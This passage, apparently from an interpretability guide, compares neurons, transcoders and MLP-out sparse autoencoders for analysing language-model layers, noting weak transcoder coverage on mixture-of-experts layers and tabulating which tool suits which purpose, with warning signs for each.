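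Shabalin and Piotrowski trained a transcoder on a mixture-of-experts layer, and only about a quarter of the neurons had a matching feature. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than about four features per neuron, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models for now. The neurons may also be more specific in these models. In the word-pair test on Gemma 4 26B-A4B, 20.1 per cent of pairs had a match among the experts' neurons, far more than in the dense models.

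### The choice by purpose

For a dense model, the evidence supports the following starting points.

| Purpose | Suitable tool | Reason | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining one prompt | Neurons first, then a transcoder if the graph is too large | Neurons need no training, and a good transcoder can give a more compact graph | Hundreds of unlabelled neurons, or much of the influence passing through error nodes |
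| Describing what a layer writes | MLP-out SAE | It trains on that vector and covers more of it than a few neurons do | Labels based only on the strongest activations |
| Finding a narrow concept | Wide transcoder | It can give rare concepts their own features | A high probing score from a feature whose strongest examples lack the concept |
| Reading general connections | Transcoder | The weight between two features doesn't depend on the text | Large weights between features that are never active together, or features missing from a second training run |
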